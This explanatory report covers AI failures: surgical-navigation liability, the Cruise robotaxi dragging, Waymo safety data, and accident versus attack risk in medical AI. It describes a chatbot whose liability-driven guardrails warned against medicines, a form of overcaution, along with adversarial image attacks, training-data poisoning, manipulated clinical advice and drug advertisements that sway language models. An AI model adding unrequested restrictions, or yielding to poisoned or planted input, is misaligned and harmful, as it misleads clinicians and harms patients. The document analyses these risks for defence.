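A few reports do blame the AI directly. One alleged that Sonio Detect, which helps analyse prenatal ultrasound images, was labelling fetal structures as the wrong body parts. It did not mention any harm to patients, and the manufacturer, Samsung Medison, told Reuters that the report "does not indicate any safety issue". At least 16 reports claimed that Medtronic's AI-assisted heart monitors had failed to recognise abnormal rhythms or pauses. Medtronic reviewed all 16 and concluded that its device had missed only one abnormal event. It attributed some of the others to problems with displaying data,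 but declined to explain fully what had happened in each. An investigator with access to the device may therefore confirm far fewer failures than were reported, but in this case the investigator was the manufacturer.

Recalls are firmer evidence than reports, because a company has acknowledged a problem that needs correcting. According to Reuters, a research letter by researchers from Johns Hopkins, Georgetown and Yale, published in *JAMA Health Forum* in August 2025, linked 60 AI devices to 182 recalls. Of these recalls, 43% came less than a year after authorisation, about twice the rate for all devices authorised under similar rules. This may be because most AI devices reach the market without being tested on patients, so early users discover the faults.

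But the comparison may exaggerate the difference. Many AI devices are new, and a device authorised two years ago cannot yet have been recalled in its fifth year. This raises the share of early recalls unless the researchers allowed for it. Recalls also do not always involve the AI (the recall of the badly calibrated suction instruments did not), and some correct a problem before it hurts anyone.

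The FDA now has fewer people to investigate such questions. Current and former agency scientists told Reuters that about 15 of the 40 AI scientists in a key testing unit were laid off or chose to leave in early 2025. They had tried to "break" the models in new devices and checked whether performance got worse over time. A health department spokesperson said the FDA applies the same rigorous standards to AI devices as to any other product and is still recruiting.

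ECRI's reporting network may gather better information. *ECRI expands reporting network to AI errors* (Taylor, 2026) describes the August 2026 change as a way for healthcare providers to report AI-related risks. The reports are voluntary, so the network, like the FDA's database, cannot show how often problems occur. It could still help to find causes if the reports include the software version, the AI's output and what staff did in response, details that seem to be missing for TruDi.

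### Who may be liable

Who might be liable depends largely on which explanation is right. A bad label would suggest that whoever built or adopted the model was responsible, and a badly calibrated instrument would suggest that its manufacturer was. A mistake in registration could be the responsibility of the surgeon or the hospital. *AI Litigation Update*, a note on Ralph's case by the law firm Manatt, raises the question of how courts will divide liability between the supplier of an AI component, the manufacturer that adopts it and the healthcare provider. No court has decided this for TruDi.

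Part of Acclarent's defence is that it only distributed TruDi and did not design or manufacture it. The FDA's 2020 clearance summary for version 2 partly supports this, since it names Biosense Webster (Israel) as the manufacturer and Acclarent as the distributor. Texas law generally protects a company that sold a product it did not make, with exceptions such as when the company took part in the design. In 2024, Ralph's lawyer wanted to find out, among other things, whether Acclarent had taken part in designing the AI, and he asked whether its own engineers had redesigned the software.

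The trial court ordered Acclarent to testify and hand over documents, but the appeals court reversed the order in June 2024. Walker wrote that Ralph had not shown that the benefit of questioning the company before a lawsuit outweighed the burden on it. Acclarent had offered a written statement naming the AI's supplier, and Ralph already had evidence from the surgeon and the monitoring company. The ruling followed the ordinary rules, but it meant Ralph had to decide whether to blame the AI before she could see how it worked, and her deadline for suing was two weeks away.

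Doctors' organisations worry that liability will fall on the surgeon. The American Medical Association argued in late 2026 that physicians, AI developers and healthcare organisations each have distinct responsibilities (Vaidya, 2026, *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI*). It also argued that physicians should not be responsible for preventing AI from harming patients when much of the AI's development and use is outside their control. The association represents doctors and so has an interest in this view, but the view is reasonable for a system like TruDi. A surgeon can test the displayed position by touching a known landmark with the instrument, but has no comparable way to test a labelling model during an operation.

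On 21 September 2026 the Fifth Court of Appeals in Texas rejected Acclarent's petition over redacted parts of documents in a lawsuit, Asharq Al-Awsat reports. The lawsuit is probably Ralph's, because Fernihough sued in federal court. The ruling concerned access to evidence, not whether TruDi had injured anyone. Internal documents could show how the company tested the labels and what, if anything, the 80% goal referred to. They are less likely to show where the icon was on Dean's screen when the arteries were injured.

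## A driverless car whose safety manoeuvre caused the injury

On the night of 2 October 2023, a driverless taxi in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, stopped, and then drove on for about 20 feet with her underneath. The car belonged to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, and had no passengers. It recorded video, sensor readings and its software's interpretation of them, whereas the TruDi system may have kept no record of what the surgeon saw. Cruise (2024) later released two investigations it had commissioned. The engineering firm Exponent examined the technical causes, and the law firm Quinn Emanuel examined what the company had told regulators.

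### The crash, second by second

The Cruise car and a Nissan with a human driver were waiting side by side at a red light. When it turned green, both drove towards a crosswalk on the far side of the junction, where a woman had begun to cross against a "Do Not Walk" signal. She walked through the Cruise car's lane and stopped in the Nissan's lane because oncoming traffic blocked her way. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, combined the timelines from the two investigations. The table counts seconds from the moment the Cruise car hit her:

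| Seconds | Event |
|---|---|
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits the woman at about 22 mph without braking |
| −2.0 | The Cruise car's software loses track of her, and identifies her only intermittently afterwards |
| −0.78 | She lands in the Cruise car's lane, about 21 feet ahead of it |
| −0.25 | The software sends commands to brake and steer away, at 19.1 mph |
| 0 | The car hits her at 18.6 mph, and a front wheel then runs over her |
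| 1.78 | The car stops |
| 1.83 | The car moves off again and reaches 7.7 mph |
| 5.8 | A mismatch between the wheels' rotation triggers another stop |
| 8.8 | The car comes to rest, about 20 feet further on |

Exponent concluded that a reasonable human driver would probably have hit her too, because people typically need two to three seconds to react to an unexpected hazard at night, and the car would have taken about another second to stop. Its findings about the automated car seem inconsistent. It calculated that the car would have avoided her completely by braking at −0.78 seconds, just as she landed, but its summary says the collision may have been unavoidable even if the car had reacted two seconds earlier, when the Nissan hit her.

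Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, argues that the car had time to stop. Braking at −0.78 seconds would have required an instant response, but the car had earlier warnings. Its software had predicted paths for the woman and the Nissan that were consistent with a collision, but used them only to check whether either would get in the car's way. The car had also sped up from about 5.5 to 13.5 mph while she was crossing its lane, because a machine-learning model predicted that she would have left the lane before the car arrived. The prediction was correct, but California law requires drivers to slow down for a pedestrian in a crosswalk, and the extra speed left less time to react to anything unexpected.

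### Why the car moved again

After a crash, Cruise's software either kept the car still or pulled it over out of traffic. According to the defect notice published by the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the choice depended on who was involved, where the impact was and how severe it seemed. Pulling over was a safety measure, since a car that stops in a traffic lane can cause another crash. The industry calls the intended result a "minimal risk condition", although Koopman points out that the term means only a stable stop and doesn't guarantee that the risk is minimal.

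The software used the latest tracking data to work out where the impact was. The woman was so low and so close that the lidar, which measures distances with laser light, could detect only one raised leg, bent towards the next lane. The software therefore calculated that she was beside the car, classed the crash as a side impact and made the car pull over. If it had registered a frontal impact, it would have made an emergency stop. Recognising her as a person would have made no difference, because the software's response already treated anything that was not a vehicle or other large object as a person.

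The car was already in the outermost lane, where the manoeuvre was supposed to take it. But its digital map mislabelled the edge of that lane, so the software did not treat the position as a place to stop. The car would probably have stayed where it was if the software had located the impact correctly or if the map had been right.

Exponent found no hardware failures or software faults that could have contributed. Apart from the map label, this resembles the loss of the Mars Polar Lander, since the software followed its rules but had misclassified the situation. The car stopped when it did because the woman's body was resisting its movement, which made one wheel rotate differently from the others, and the software wrongly treated this as a loss of driving ability. Otherwise the car could have dragged her for up to 100 feet. A side camera had her legs in view the whole time.

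The defect notice describes the dangerous condition as a pedestrian "positioned low on the ground" in the car's path. The full combination was more unusual: another vehicle had thrown her there moments earlier, the lidar could barely detect her, her leg pointed to one side, and the map was wrong. According to Koopman, Cruise staff called the idea of tracking a pedestrian through such a crash "unrealistic" and an "insane hypothetical". This suggests, but doesn't prove, that they had not tested the combination.

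Remote staff in Arizona connected to the car within five seconds of the impact, but it had started moving again a twentieth of a second after it stopped. Koopman's *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024) argues that waiting for the staff's confirmation before moving, or keeping a safety driver in the car, could have prevented the dragging. He suggests that Cruise may have automated the decision to move because people had criticised its cars for blocking traffic.

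### What Cruise told regulators

By the next morning, more than 100 Cruise employees knew about the dragging. Staff met NHTSA and the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues permits for driverless cars, and decided to let a 45-second video "speak for itself". Quinn Emanuel concluded that staff played the video, or tried to, over a faulty internet connection. Staff did not mention the dragging. The DMV says the video it saw ended when the car first stopped. The video played properly at a meeting with city officials the same day, and one official asked whether the car was moving with the woman underneath.

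Cruise's first two written reports to NHTSA also left out the dragging, and journalists saw a clip that ended before the Cruise car hit her. Quinn Emanuel attributed all this to poor leadership and a fixation on correcting news reports that had ignored the Nissan. It found no proof that staff intended to mislead regulators. But it interviewed only people from Cruise's side, and some of them said they had heard that a colleague was relieved the DMV hadn't noticed.

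The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, citing the car's behaviour and the company's failure to disclose it. Cruise then stopped driverless operations everywhere and recalled the software in 950 vehicles. Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024) reports that the chief executive resigned and that the company dismissed nine other executives and laid off 24% of its staff. General Motors abandoned Cruise's robotaxis later in 2024, according to a TechCrunch report cited in *Navigating the Edge with the State-of-the-Art Insights into Corner Case Identification* (2025).

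The poor disclosure mattered for safety because other Cruise cars with the same fault were still on California's roads. Cruise did not give the DMV a copy of the full video until 13 October, and three days later it answered the agency's questions about why the car had moved again. The DMV meeting had originally been scheduled to discuss expanding the fleet.

Other developers can learn a good deal from the published investigations, but they could learn more from the recordings. Cruise blacked out many technical details, and neither investigation covered its wider safety practices. Koopman advises readers to assume that both reports present the company as favourably as possible.

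### Waymo's comparison with human drivers

We can learn little from one terrible crash about how safe driverless cars are on average, and the evidence from Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, is very good. Its cars had driven 170.7 million miles without a human driver by the end of 2025 and reached 200 million in February 2026, according to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026).

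In a published comparison, Waymo's researchers compared the company's crashes per mile with a rate for human drivers. Over the first 7.1 million miles, Waymo's rate was 55% lower for crashes reported to the police and 80% lower for crashes with any reported injury. Driverless-car companies must report even minor crashes, but human drivers often don't report them, so the researchers raised the human rate to allow for unreported crashes. If they raised it too much, Waymo would look safer than it is.

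Insurance claims provide a check that doesn't depend on police reports. Over 25.3 million miles, Waymo had 88% fewer property-damage claims and 92% fewer bodily-injury claims than human drivers, after adjustment for where the cars drove. The reductions were 86% and 90% when the comparison included only newer cars with modern driver-assistance features, so the age of the human-driven cars explains very little of the gap.

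Waymo staff also took part in the insurance research, so outside checks are desirable. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) provides a partial check by comparing the kinds of crashes that driverless cars and humans have. Its results fit a later Waymo study of 56.7 million miles, in which crashes between vehicles at intersections fell the most. But the method cannot show how often crashes happen, so a company with twice as many crashes of every kind would get the same result.

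The large reductions in injuries are probably real, and as with breast screening, delaying a system this beneficial would also harm people. But the reductions don't establish that Waymo prevents deaths, because deaths are much rarer than injuries. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) gives national averages for human drivers of about 2.1 police-reported crashes per million miles and 1.1 to 1.4 fatal crashes per 100 million. At those rates, human drivers would have about 420 police-reported crashes in 200 million miles, but only two or three fatal ones. Even if Waymo's cars had no fatal crashes over that distance, by the rule of three their true rate could be as high as 1.5 per 100 million miles, slightly worse than the human average.

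The figures also don't apply to other companies' cars. Cruise had driven more than five million miles before its first pedestrian injury. By the same rule, that record was compatible with one such injury every 1.7 million miles.

### A power cut that stalled a fleet

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, nearly a third of the utility's customers there, according to Tech Newsday's *Waymo suspends San Francisco robotaxi service after power outage*. Traffic lights went dark across much of the city. Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025) describes videos of Waymo cars stopped in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing.

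The cars' software treats a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes sends remote staff a request to confirm that it is safe to go. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, and that a surge of these requests created a backlog. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that the outage also knocked out mobile phone networks.

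Such a system can jam quickly. Suppose remote staff can answer 10 requests a minute and normally receive 5, so hardly any car waits. If a power cut raises this to 15 a minute, the backlog grows by 5 a minute. After an hour, 300 cars are waiting, and a new request waits half an hour. Stalled cars can also trap each other. Stanford CIS, a law and technology centre, notes that some robotaxis were blocking others, so staff may have to free certain cars first. This is difficult if the system handles each car separately.

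This was a common-cause failure. A remote human is a sensible backup for one car at one broken traffic light, but when hundreds of lights fail together, all the cars need the same backup at once. The 7,000 crossings all took place during one outage, so they count as only one test of how the fleet copes with such an event.

The power cut would not worsen Waymo's crash rates, because a car that stops and hits nothing adds no crash and probably no insurance claim. But stalled cars could cause harm by holding up an ambulance or people fleeing a fire. Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) quotes Koopman as saying that regulators would be "derelict" if they did not now require proof that the cars could handle an earthquake.

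Waymo told its cars to pull over, returned them to depots in waves and resumed service on Sunday afternoon. It then began updating the whole fleet's software to give the cars more information about regional power cuts, according to Smart Cities Dive. A single update like this can fix a fault that could stop every car.

If the Cruise car had waited for a human in 2023, the woman might not have been dragged, but during the 2025 power cut, cars waiting for humans blocked the streets. Koopman's proposal applies only after a collision, so it would rarely create a queue in normal times. An earthquake that caused many collisions at once could still overwhelm the remote staff.

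### Compared with the medical cases

The Cruise car's remote staff had a twentieth of a second to intervene, whereas a sinus surgeon can at least stop moving an instrument if the screen seems wrong. With so little time, remote staff can act as a safeguard only if the car is designed to stay still until someone responds.

The recordings made the cause much easier to find than in the TruDi cases. Exponent could replay the crash frame by frame and compare the woman's real position with the one the software had calculated. Without the software's data, investigators might never have found the map error, since video alone would show only a car moving off. Cruise could also say that its corrected software would have kept the car still in the same situation, and engineers can test that claim by running the new version on the recorded data.

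Driverless-car companies also know how many miles their cars have driven, whereas the number of TruDi operations is not public. Knowing the mileage makes it possible to calculate a crash rate and compare it with that of human drivers. But mileage is the wrong measure of experience for failures like the one in December 2025, because a fleet could drive another 200 million miles without encountering a second city-wide power cut.

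## How accidents differ from deliberate attacks

The Cruise car's dragging of a pedestrian and the tripling of Mia's recall rate in Aberdeen were both accidents. An attacker tries to make a system fail and can look for the rare cases in which it will. An error rate or a crash rate per mile is therefore useful evidence about accidents but poor evidence about attacks.

### Average loss and worst loss

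Let L(x) be the harm that results when a system receives the input x, which could be a scan, a patient's record or a typed question. The two risks are:

Accident risk = Σ P(x) · L(x), summed over the inputs the system meets

Attack risk = max L(x), over the inputs an attacker can produce

P(x) is how often input x turns up in ordinary use. Accident risk is an average, so a very harmful input that almost never turns up adds little to it. P(x) is missing from the second formula because an attacker chooses the input.

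Suppose a model makes a dangerous error on 1 input in 10,000. In a million routine cases, it will make about 100 such errors. An attacker who can find and submit one of the inputs that cause them will get a dangerous error nearly every time.

An attacker may not need long to find an input that causes a dangerous error. If a model makes such an error on 1 in 10,000 ordinary inputs, and an attacker can try these inputs at random and see the results, the chance of at least one dangerous error in k tries is 1 − (1 − 1/10,000)ᵏ. This reaches 95% at about 30,000 tries, which take a little over eight hours at one try per second. If the developer cut the error rate to a tenth, a million routine cases would produce 10 dangerous errors instead of 100, a large improvement for patients. The attacker would then need about three and a half days for the same chance of success, and a single success might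 be enough.

Extra checks protect better against accidents than against deliberate attacks. Suppose two programs check prescriptions, each misses 1% of the dangerous ones, and their misses are independent. Together they miss 1% of 1%, or one dangerous prescription in 10,000. But an attacker who knows which prescriptions both programs miss can submit only those, and all of them will get through. A third independent check with the same miss rate would cut accidental misses to one in a million, but it would stop the attacker only if it caught every prescription that gets past the first two.

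The second formula gives the worst possible harm. To estimate the expected harm, a hospital would also need to know how often attacks will happen. The model with 100 dangerous errors per million cases makes them even if nobody attacks it, and an attacker would have to succeed 100 times to do as much damage. For most hospitals, accidents may well be the larger problem. But past experience is less useful for predicting the number of attacks than the number of accidents, because people can start attacking as soon as they have something to gain.

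### Attacks on medical AI

An adversarial attack makes a small, carefully designed change to an input so that the model confidently gives a wrong output. Finlayson, Bowers and colleagues brought such attacks to doctors' attention in *Adversarial Attacks on Medical Machine Learning*, published in *Science* in 2019. The researchers got a model to classify harmless moles as malignant with 100% confidence, according to Cosmos' *Researchers warn medical AI is vulnerable to attack*. Such changes can be invisible to a person. Finlayson and colleagues note that small changes of wording can also fool a program that reads text, such as a hypothetical one that estimates a patient's risk of opioid misuse.

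The Aberdeen fault was visible in the monthly totals because the upgrade affected nearly every image. An attacker could alter one patient's image without changing the totals.

The most plausible motive for an attack is money. The Berkman Klein Center (2019), a Harvard research centre whose members worked on the paper, describes it as focusing particularly on fraud. If an insurer paid for removing a mole only when an AI system classified it as malignant, a dishonest clinic would profit from the error the researchers produced, in which a benign mole is classified as malignant. The clinic takes the pictures itself, so it would not need to break into anyone's computers.

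In 2019, when far fewer hospitals relied on such models, the *Science* paper reported no known attack of this kind in healthcare. Even then, this was only weak evidence that there had been none, because a successful attack can look like an ordinary mistake.

An attacker can also interfere with a model before anyone uses it. Alber, Yang and Alyakin (2025), in *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, simulated this by adding false medical information to a popular training dataset. Even a small amount caused models to give harmful answers. One of the researchers, the neurosurgeon Eric Oermann, told NYU Langone that language models "heavily rely on unverified training data", much of which comes from the web.

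An attacker who poisons a model's training data never has to submit an input to the model. Ordinary users asking routine questions would get the harmful answers, which would look like an accident to a hospital. Testing may not help, because standard benchmarks failed to detect the manipulation, according to *Data Poisoning*, an article by the software company AMPLYFI. Alber and colleagues instead propose checking each answer against a database of established medical relationships, such as which drugs treat which diseases. This works whether somebody planted the falsehood or the model picked it up from a web page whose author made an honest mistake, but it can't protect against falsehoods about things the database doesn't cover.

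### Doctors who receive manipulated advice

Doctors, who are usually expected to catch AI errors, can miss advice that has been deliberately made harmful. Hudes's *Who pays physicians to catch AI medical errors?* describes a 2026 preprint in which 225 physicians read written cases about patients in neurological intensive care, with AI advice attached. The physicians made harmful choices in 49.4% of the targeted decisions when the researchers had steered the advice towards harm, compared with 2.0% when the advice was sound. Only two of the 225 detected the manipulation.

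These figures are alarming, but they come from written cases in a study that has not been peer reviewed. The 2.0% also describes physicians who had good advice. Some of them would probably have chosen badly without it, so the gap between the two figures may overstate how much harm the manipulation did.

The physicians avoided harm in about half of the targeted decisions, and nearly all of them did so without realising that anyone had tampered with the advice. They presumably just disagreed with it. If an AI system accidentally gives harmful advice in one case in 1,000, physicians who reject half of that advice reduce the harm to one case in 2,000. An attacker who can steer the advice in every case would still succeed in half of them.

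Doctors seem to cope better with advice that is merely poor. Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, first checked an AI system's recommendations against the records of 6,928 sepsis patients. The recommendations were better than the original doctors' decisions overall, but much worse in complex cases. The researchers then gave 228 US critical care physicians six complex decisions. Those who saw simple recommendations chose the best treatment 56.3% of the time, compared with 31.8% if they had always followed the AI.

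The two experiments measured different things, so their percentages are not comparable. There is still reason to expect a difference, because the sepsis system performed worst in complicated cases, where an experienced doctor is already on guard, while an attacker can put bad advice in a case that looks simple.

Training may not be enough to protect doctors from accidental or deliberate AI errors. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* describes a trial with 44 physicians who had all completed a 20-hour course on AI. Researchers randomly assigned them to receive either correct suggestions from ChatGPT or suggestions with serious errors inserted, and those given the flawed suggestions scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning. The trial can't show whether physicians without the course would have done even worse. The inserted errors were meant to imitate plausible mistakes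 that language models make on their own, but a physician reading one of the flawed suggestions could not have told whether the error was accidental or sabotage.

### Warning signs, fixes and defences

The main practical differences are these:

| | Accident | Attack |
|---|---|---|
| Warning signs | Near misses, or a change in monthly totals | Possibly none before the first success |
| Repetition | When the same conditions return | For as long as the attacker gains from it |
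| After a fix | The cause does not adapt | The attacker can look for another weakness |
| Useful test | A large sample of typical cases | A deliberate search for the worst case |
| Main legal question | Was anyone negligent, or the product defective? | Who did it, and who should have prevented it? |

After an accident, engineers can look for conditions that the failures have in common, as the hospital physicist did with the Therac-25. An attacker can avoid leaving such a pattern, and can practise on a copy of the software, where no hospital would see the failed attempts. Attacks can leave other traces, such as an unexplained login or an image file that differs from the scanner's original, but checking the model's accuracy would not reveal them.

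It may be hard to tell an accident from an attack. *Red-Teaming the Feedback Loop* (2026), a preprint on AI that handles administrative work in primary care, notes that no one had tested in simulation whether monitoring can distinguish an attack from accidental drift, and sets up a simulated clinic to do so. A hospital that mistakes an attack for drift might retrain its model on data that the attacker has altered.

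A hospital also cannot count on its doctors to notice a repeated error. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) reports experiments in which an AI system wrongly divided fictitious patients into those highly sensitive to a treatment and those who were not. Physicians treated a series of these patients but struggled to learn from the results that all of them were equally sensitive. If doctors tend to trust an AI's classification over the results they see, either a fault or an attack could continue unnoticed for a long time.

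Attackers, unlike the causes of accidents, may also adapt to a repair. When the manufacturer set new thresholds for the Aberdeen scanners, the scanners' images did not change again in response. Accidents can recur after a repair, as the Therac-25 overdoses did, but those recurred because AECL had misjudged the cause and the machine had a second fault. To know whether a repair has stopped an attacker, someone has to try to get around it as an attacker would. Finlayson and colleagues suggest that regulators should assess resistance to attack when they review medical devices that use machine learning.

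Many defences work against accidents or attacks, but not both. Restricting who can submit images to a model will keep some attackers out, but it would not have helped patients with asthma in the pneumonia project. Representative test data help to estimate the risk of accidents, but are of little use for estimating the risk of attacks. Epic's refusal to publish the details of its sepsis model may have made the model slightly harder to attack, but it also made it harder for hospitals to discover that antibiotic orders were among the inputs. Publishing the details would have been the better choice, since there were no known attackers and thousands of patients had sepsis.

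A few safeguards help against both accidents and attacks because they work whatever the cause. The Therac-20's hardware interlocks would have stopped a malicious operator at the keyboard as they stopped a software fault. A limit in software is weaker protection, since someone who can alter the system's advice may also be able to alter the limit.

### Who answers for the harm

After an accident, the people harmed usually have to show that someone was negligent or that a product was defective. A deliberate attack is normally a crime, and the attacker bears most of the blame. But if the police never find the attacker, the patient will ask whether the hospital, the manufacturer or the doctor should have prevented the attack.

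AI puts doctors in an awkward position even when no one attacks it. Christopher Myers, a professor at Johns Hopkins, and two co-authors argue that health systems expect doctors to rely on AI to reduce errors while holding them responsible for knowing when to overrule it. Johns Hopkins Medicine's *Rx* (2025) quotes them as calling this "an immense, almost superhuman, burden", and Myers adds that hospitals are adopting AI much faster than lawmakers can write rules for it.

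Following an AI's advice may give doctors some protection from malpractice liability. *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* describes an experiment in which participants, including German physicians and laypeople, read about a fictional patient with ovarian cancer who came to harm after chemotherapy. The hospital's AI had recommended either a standard or an unusual dose, and the doctor had accepted or rejected the advice. Participants then judged the doctor's decision. Survey answers are not court rulings, but if courts do treat following the AI as a defense, a doctor who suspects the advice is wrong will have a legal reason to follow it anyway. That would be bad for patients when the error is accidental, and it would help an attacker who wanted doctors to act on harmful advice.

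### Structural causes

Some researchers think that dividing harm into accidents and attacks leaves out the most important causes. In *Thinking About Risks From AI*, Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) start from a similar division between accidents, in which AI systems behave in unintended ways, and misuse, in which people use AI unethically. They object that both categories direct attention to the last step before the harm, such as an engineer's carelessness or a user's malice. They add a third category, structural risk, which comes from the incentives and competition around a technology. Replacing any one person would often barely change this risk. They compare it to an avalanche, where asking why the slope became so steep may be more useful than asking what set it off.

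Zwetsloot and Dafoe's main example is an Uber test car that killed a person in 2018. Commentators first blamed the car's vision system, which would make the crash a standard technical accident. According to Zwetsloot and Dafoe, investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough for emergency braking to prevent the crash. Engineers had switched off the emergency brake because they feared that an oversensitive one would make the car look bad next to competitors' cars. They also felt pressure to impress a new chief executive, who was reportedly considering closing the project.

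A rule requiring all test cars to keep emergency braking on might have saved the victim, but a better vision system would not have. The rule would also have removed the competitive reason for turning the braking off. Cruise may have been under similar pressure, if Koopman is right that criticism of cars blocking traffic led the company to automate the decision to move after a crash.

In medicine, a structural effect can occur without any failure. *Directional AI Advice* (2026) reports a month-long randomised trial covering more than 10,000 outpatient visits at a large public hospital in China. Some patients could consult an AI chatbot before seeing the doctor. The chatbot routinely warned against medicines, especially antibiotics and traditional Chinese medicine, but recommended diagnostic tests without such warnings. Among patients with access to the chatbot, prescriptions fell and testing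 rose. *Directional AI Advice* attributes the pattern to guardrails that developers add to avoid liability.

Fewer antibiotics may be good for patients, and more tests may waste their money, so it isn't clear that anyone was harmed. If anyone was, the cause was the developer's caution rather than an attack on the chatbot or a malfunction. A developer worries more about a lawsuit over a bad drug than about the cost of an unnecessary scan, and that changes what doctors do.

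The structural view complements the other two. It explains well why a company took a risk but is less useful for finding out what went wrong inside a particular machine. For example, the Uber engineers' fear of looking bad explains why the brake was off, but someone still had to discover that it was off.

### Does "accident" excuse negligence?

Krueger (2023), in *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy*, argues that calling something an accident makes it sound unpredictable when it was often an obvious risk that people did not take seriously enough. He also objects to "misuse" because it suggests that someone intended harm, and almost nobody wants a catastrophe. He thinks most people are somewhat selfish and will accept some risk to others for a large benefit to themselves, and he expects companies to deploy AI recklessly unless regulation stops them. He is writing about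 AI catastrophes that could end humanity, including ones in which a system itself pursues a harmful goal, but his criticism of both terms applies to smaller harms too.

Several people disagreed with Krueger about the word "accident". John Wentworth replied that in engineering, an accident is usually a painfully obvious risk that nobody dealt with. Rohin Shah pointed out that people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing. He thought it was the word "structural" that excused everyone, since it suggests that no particular person or company was at fault. Krueger conceded that this was a good point, but worried that blaming developers would lead people to think that developers only need to be more careful, when the incentives push them to be less careful.

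Steven Byrnes pointed out that the commission on the Three Mile Island accident had "accident" in its title and still assigned plenty of blame. He also argued that people need a way to distinguish disasters that a system's makers wanted from those they did not, because newcomers tend to assume that warnings about AI must be about villains. Rob Bensinger objected that "accident" sounds minor, but he opposed replacing it with "recklessness". He argued that researchers who do not feel reckless would conclude that the warning was not about them, and that the discussion would turn to their psychology instead of the system's properties.

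Critics of the word "accident" have the better case. Harm can be unintended and still result from carelessness, so calling the Cruise crash an accident does not excuse Cruise, but some people will hear it as an excuse. One commenter noted that road safety experts are abandoning the term because it suggests that no one is to blame.

Krueger's remark that "a known side-effect is not an accident" is harder to answer. People who introduce AI into a breast screening programme know that it will miss some cancers that a second radiologist would have found. They expect this harm but don't intend it. The same is true of the harms from nearly every useful drug, so knowing about a harm in advance can't be enough to make someone culpable. Culpability seems to depend on whether they weighed the harm honestly against the benefit, and whether they could reasonably have reduced it. We can't determine either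 by classifying the harm as an accident or an attack.

Evidence from real incidents suggests that intention is a matter of degree. Hoffmann (2025), in *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, draws on more than 200 cases from the AI Incident Database, a public collection based on news reports. She sorts them into six mechanisms:

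| Intentional harm | Unintentional harm |
|---|---|
| Systems designed to do harm | Errors, malfunctions and bias |
| Misuse of systems built for other purposes | Failures of human oversight |
| Attacks on AI systems | Harm from using a working system in a particular setting |

Hoffmann acknowledges that many cases fall between intentional and unintentional harm because developers neglected possible effects or recklessly ignored harm that was easy to foresee. Outsiders can rarely see how a company made its decisions, so she counts cases as unintentional unless there is evidence to the contrary. This is fair to the companies, but it probably makes the unintentional cases look more innocent than they are. She keeps the two categories anyway because they call for different remedies. Better security doesn't help when a system works as designed but is used in the wrong setting, nor do performance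 standards make staff more attentive.

### Cases that are both

Many attacks exploit weaknesses that training produced by accident. For example, a model may classify a mole differently because of differences in the image that nobody can see. Such a weakness could cause few errors for years, until someone has a reason to exploit it. Fixing it to improve accuracy also stops attackers from using it, but engineers may not bother if it has little effect on the average error.

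The same weakness in a language model can lead to an accident or allow an attack. For a study published in February 2026, researchers gave language models real hospital discharge summaries, each with one fabricated recommendation added. Mount Sinai's *Can Medical AI Lie?* reports that current safeguards do not reliably separate fact from fabrication once a false claim appears in familiar clinical language. A tired doctor could put a wrong recommendation in a patient's record by copying it from another file, and a malicious employee could put it there on purpose. The model would receive the same text in both cases, and a fix that made it question the recommendation would protect the patient in both, but only the attack calls for finding out who had access to the record.

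Influence that isn't meant to cause harm is harder to classify as an accident or an attack. In another Mount Sinai study, researchers gave 12 models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic the same patient information with and without a clearly labelled drug advertisement. Across 258,559 responses, the models recommended the advertised drug 47.6% of the time with the advertisement and 35% without it, according to ConsumerAffairs' *Drug ads can influence AI treatment recommendations, study finds*. In four combinations of model and scenario, the advertisement raised the share from zero to 100%. The models generally resisted the advertisement when the drug was clinically worse, so it mostly affected choices between acceptable treatments. The study did not examine whether any patient's prescription changed.

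If an advertisement shifted a model's advice and someone was harmed as a result, the harm would count as an accident, because the advertiser wanted sales, not injuries. But advertisers, like attackers, can try thousands of wordings and keep the ones that work best. The average effect of typical advertisements would therefore underestimate the eventual effect, and developers who want to know how large that effect could be will have to search for the most persuasive advertisement themselves.

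## Random error or consistent error: an experiment on how AI models fail

Some AI safety researchers worry that an AI system could competently pursue a goal its makers never intended. Their standard example is a machine that is told to make paperclips and turns everything it can reach into paperclips. But a capable system could also do harm because its behaviour is erratic and serves no goal. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) tried to measure which kind of failure is more typical of language models. They did the work through a fellowship programme at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models.

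### Splitting error into bias and variance

A bathroom scale that always reads 2 kg too heavy has a bias. One that is right on average but can read up to 2 kg too high or too low has variance. Averaging ten readings reduces the error from variance but not the bias.

Hägele and colleagues applied the same idea to AI models. They gave a model the same question many times. The bias is the distance between its average answer and the right one, and the variance is how widely the individual answers scatter around that average:

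Error = Bias² + Variance

Error-incoherence = Variance / Error

For a question with four options, of which A is correct, the right answer is written as (1, 0, 0, 0) and the choice of B as (0, 1, 0, 0). The squared error of choosing B is (1 − 0)² + (0 − 1)² = 2. If a model picks B every time, its average answer is also B, so all of the error is bias and the incoherence is 0.

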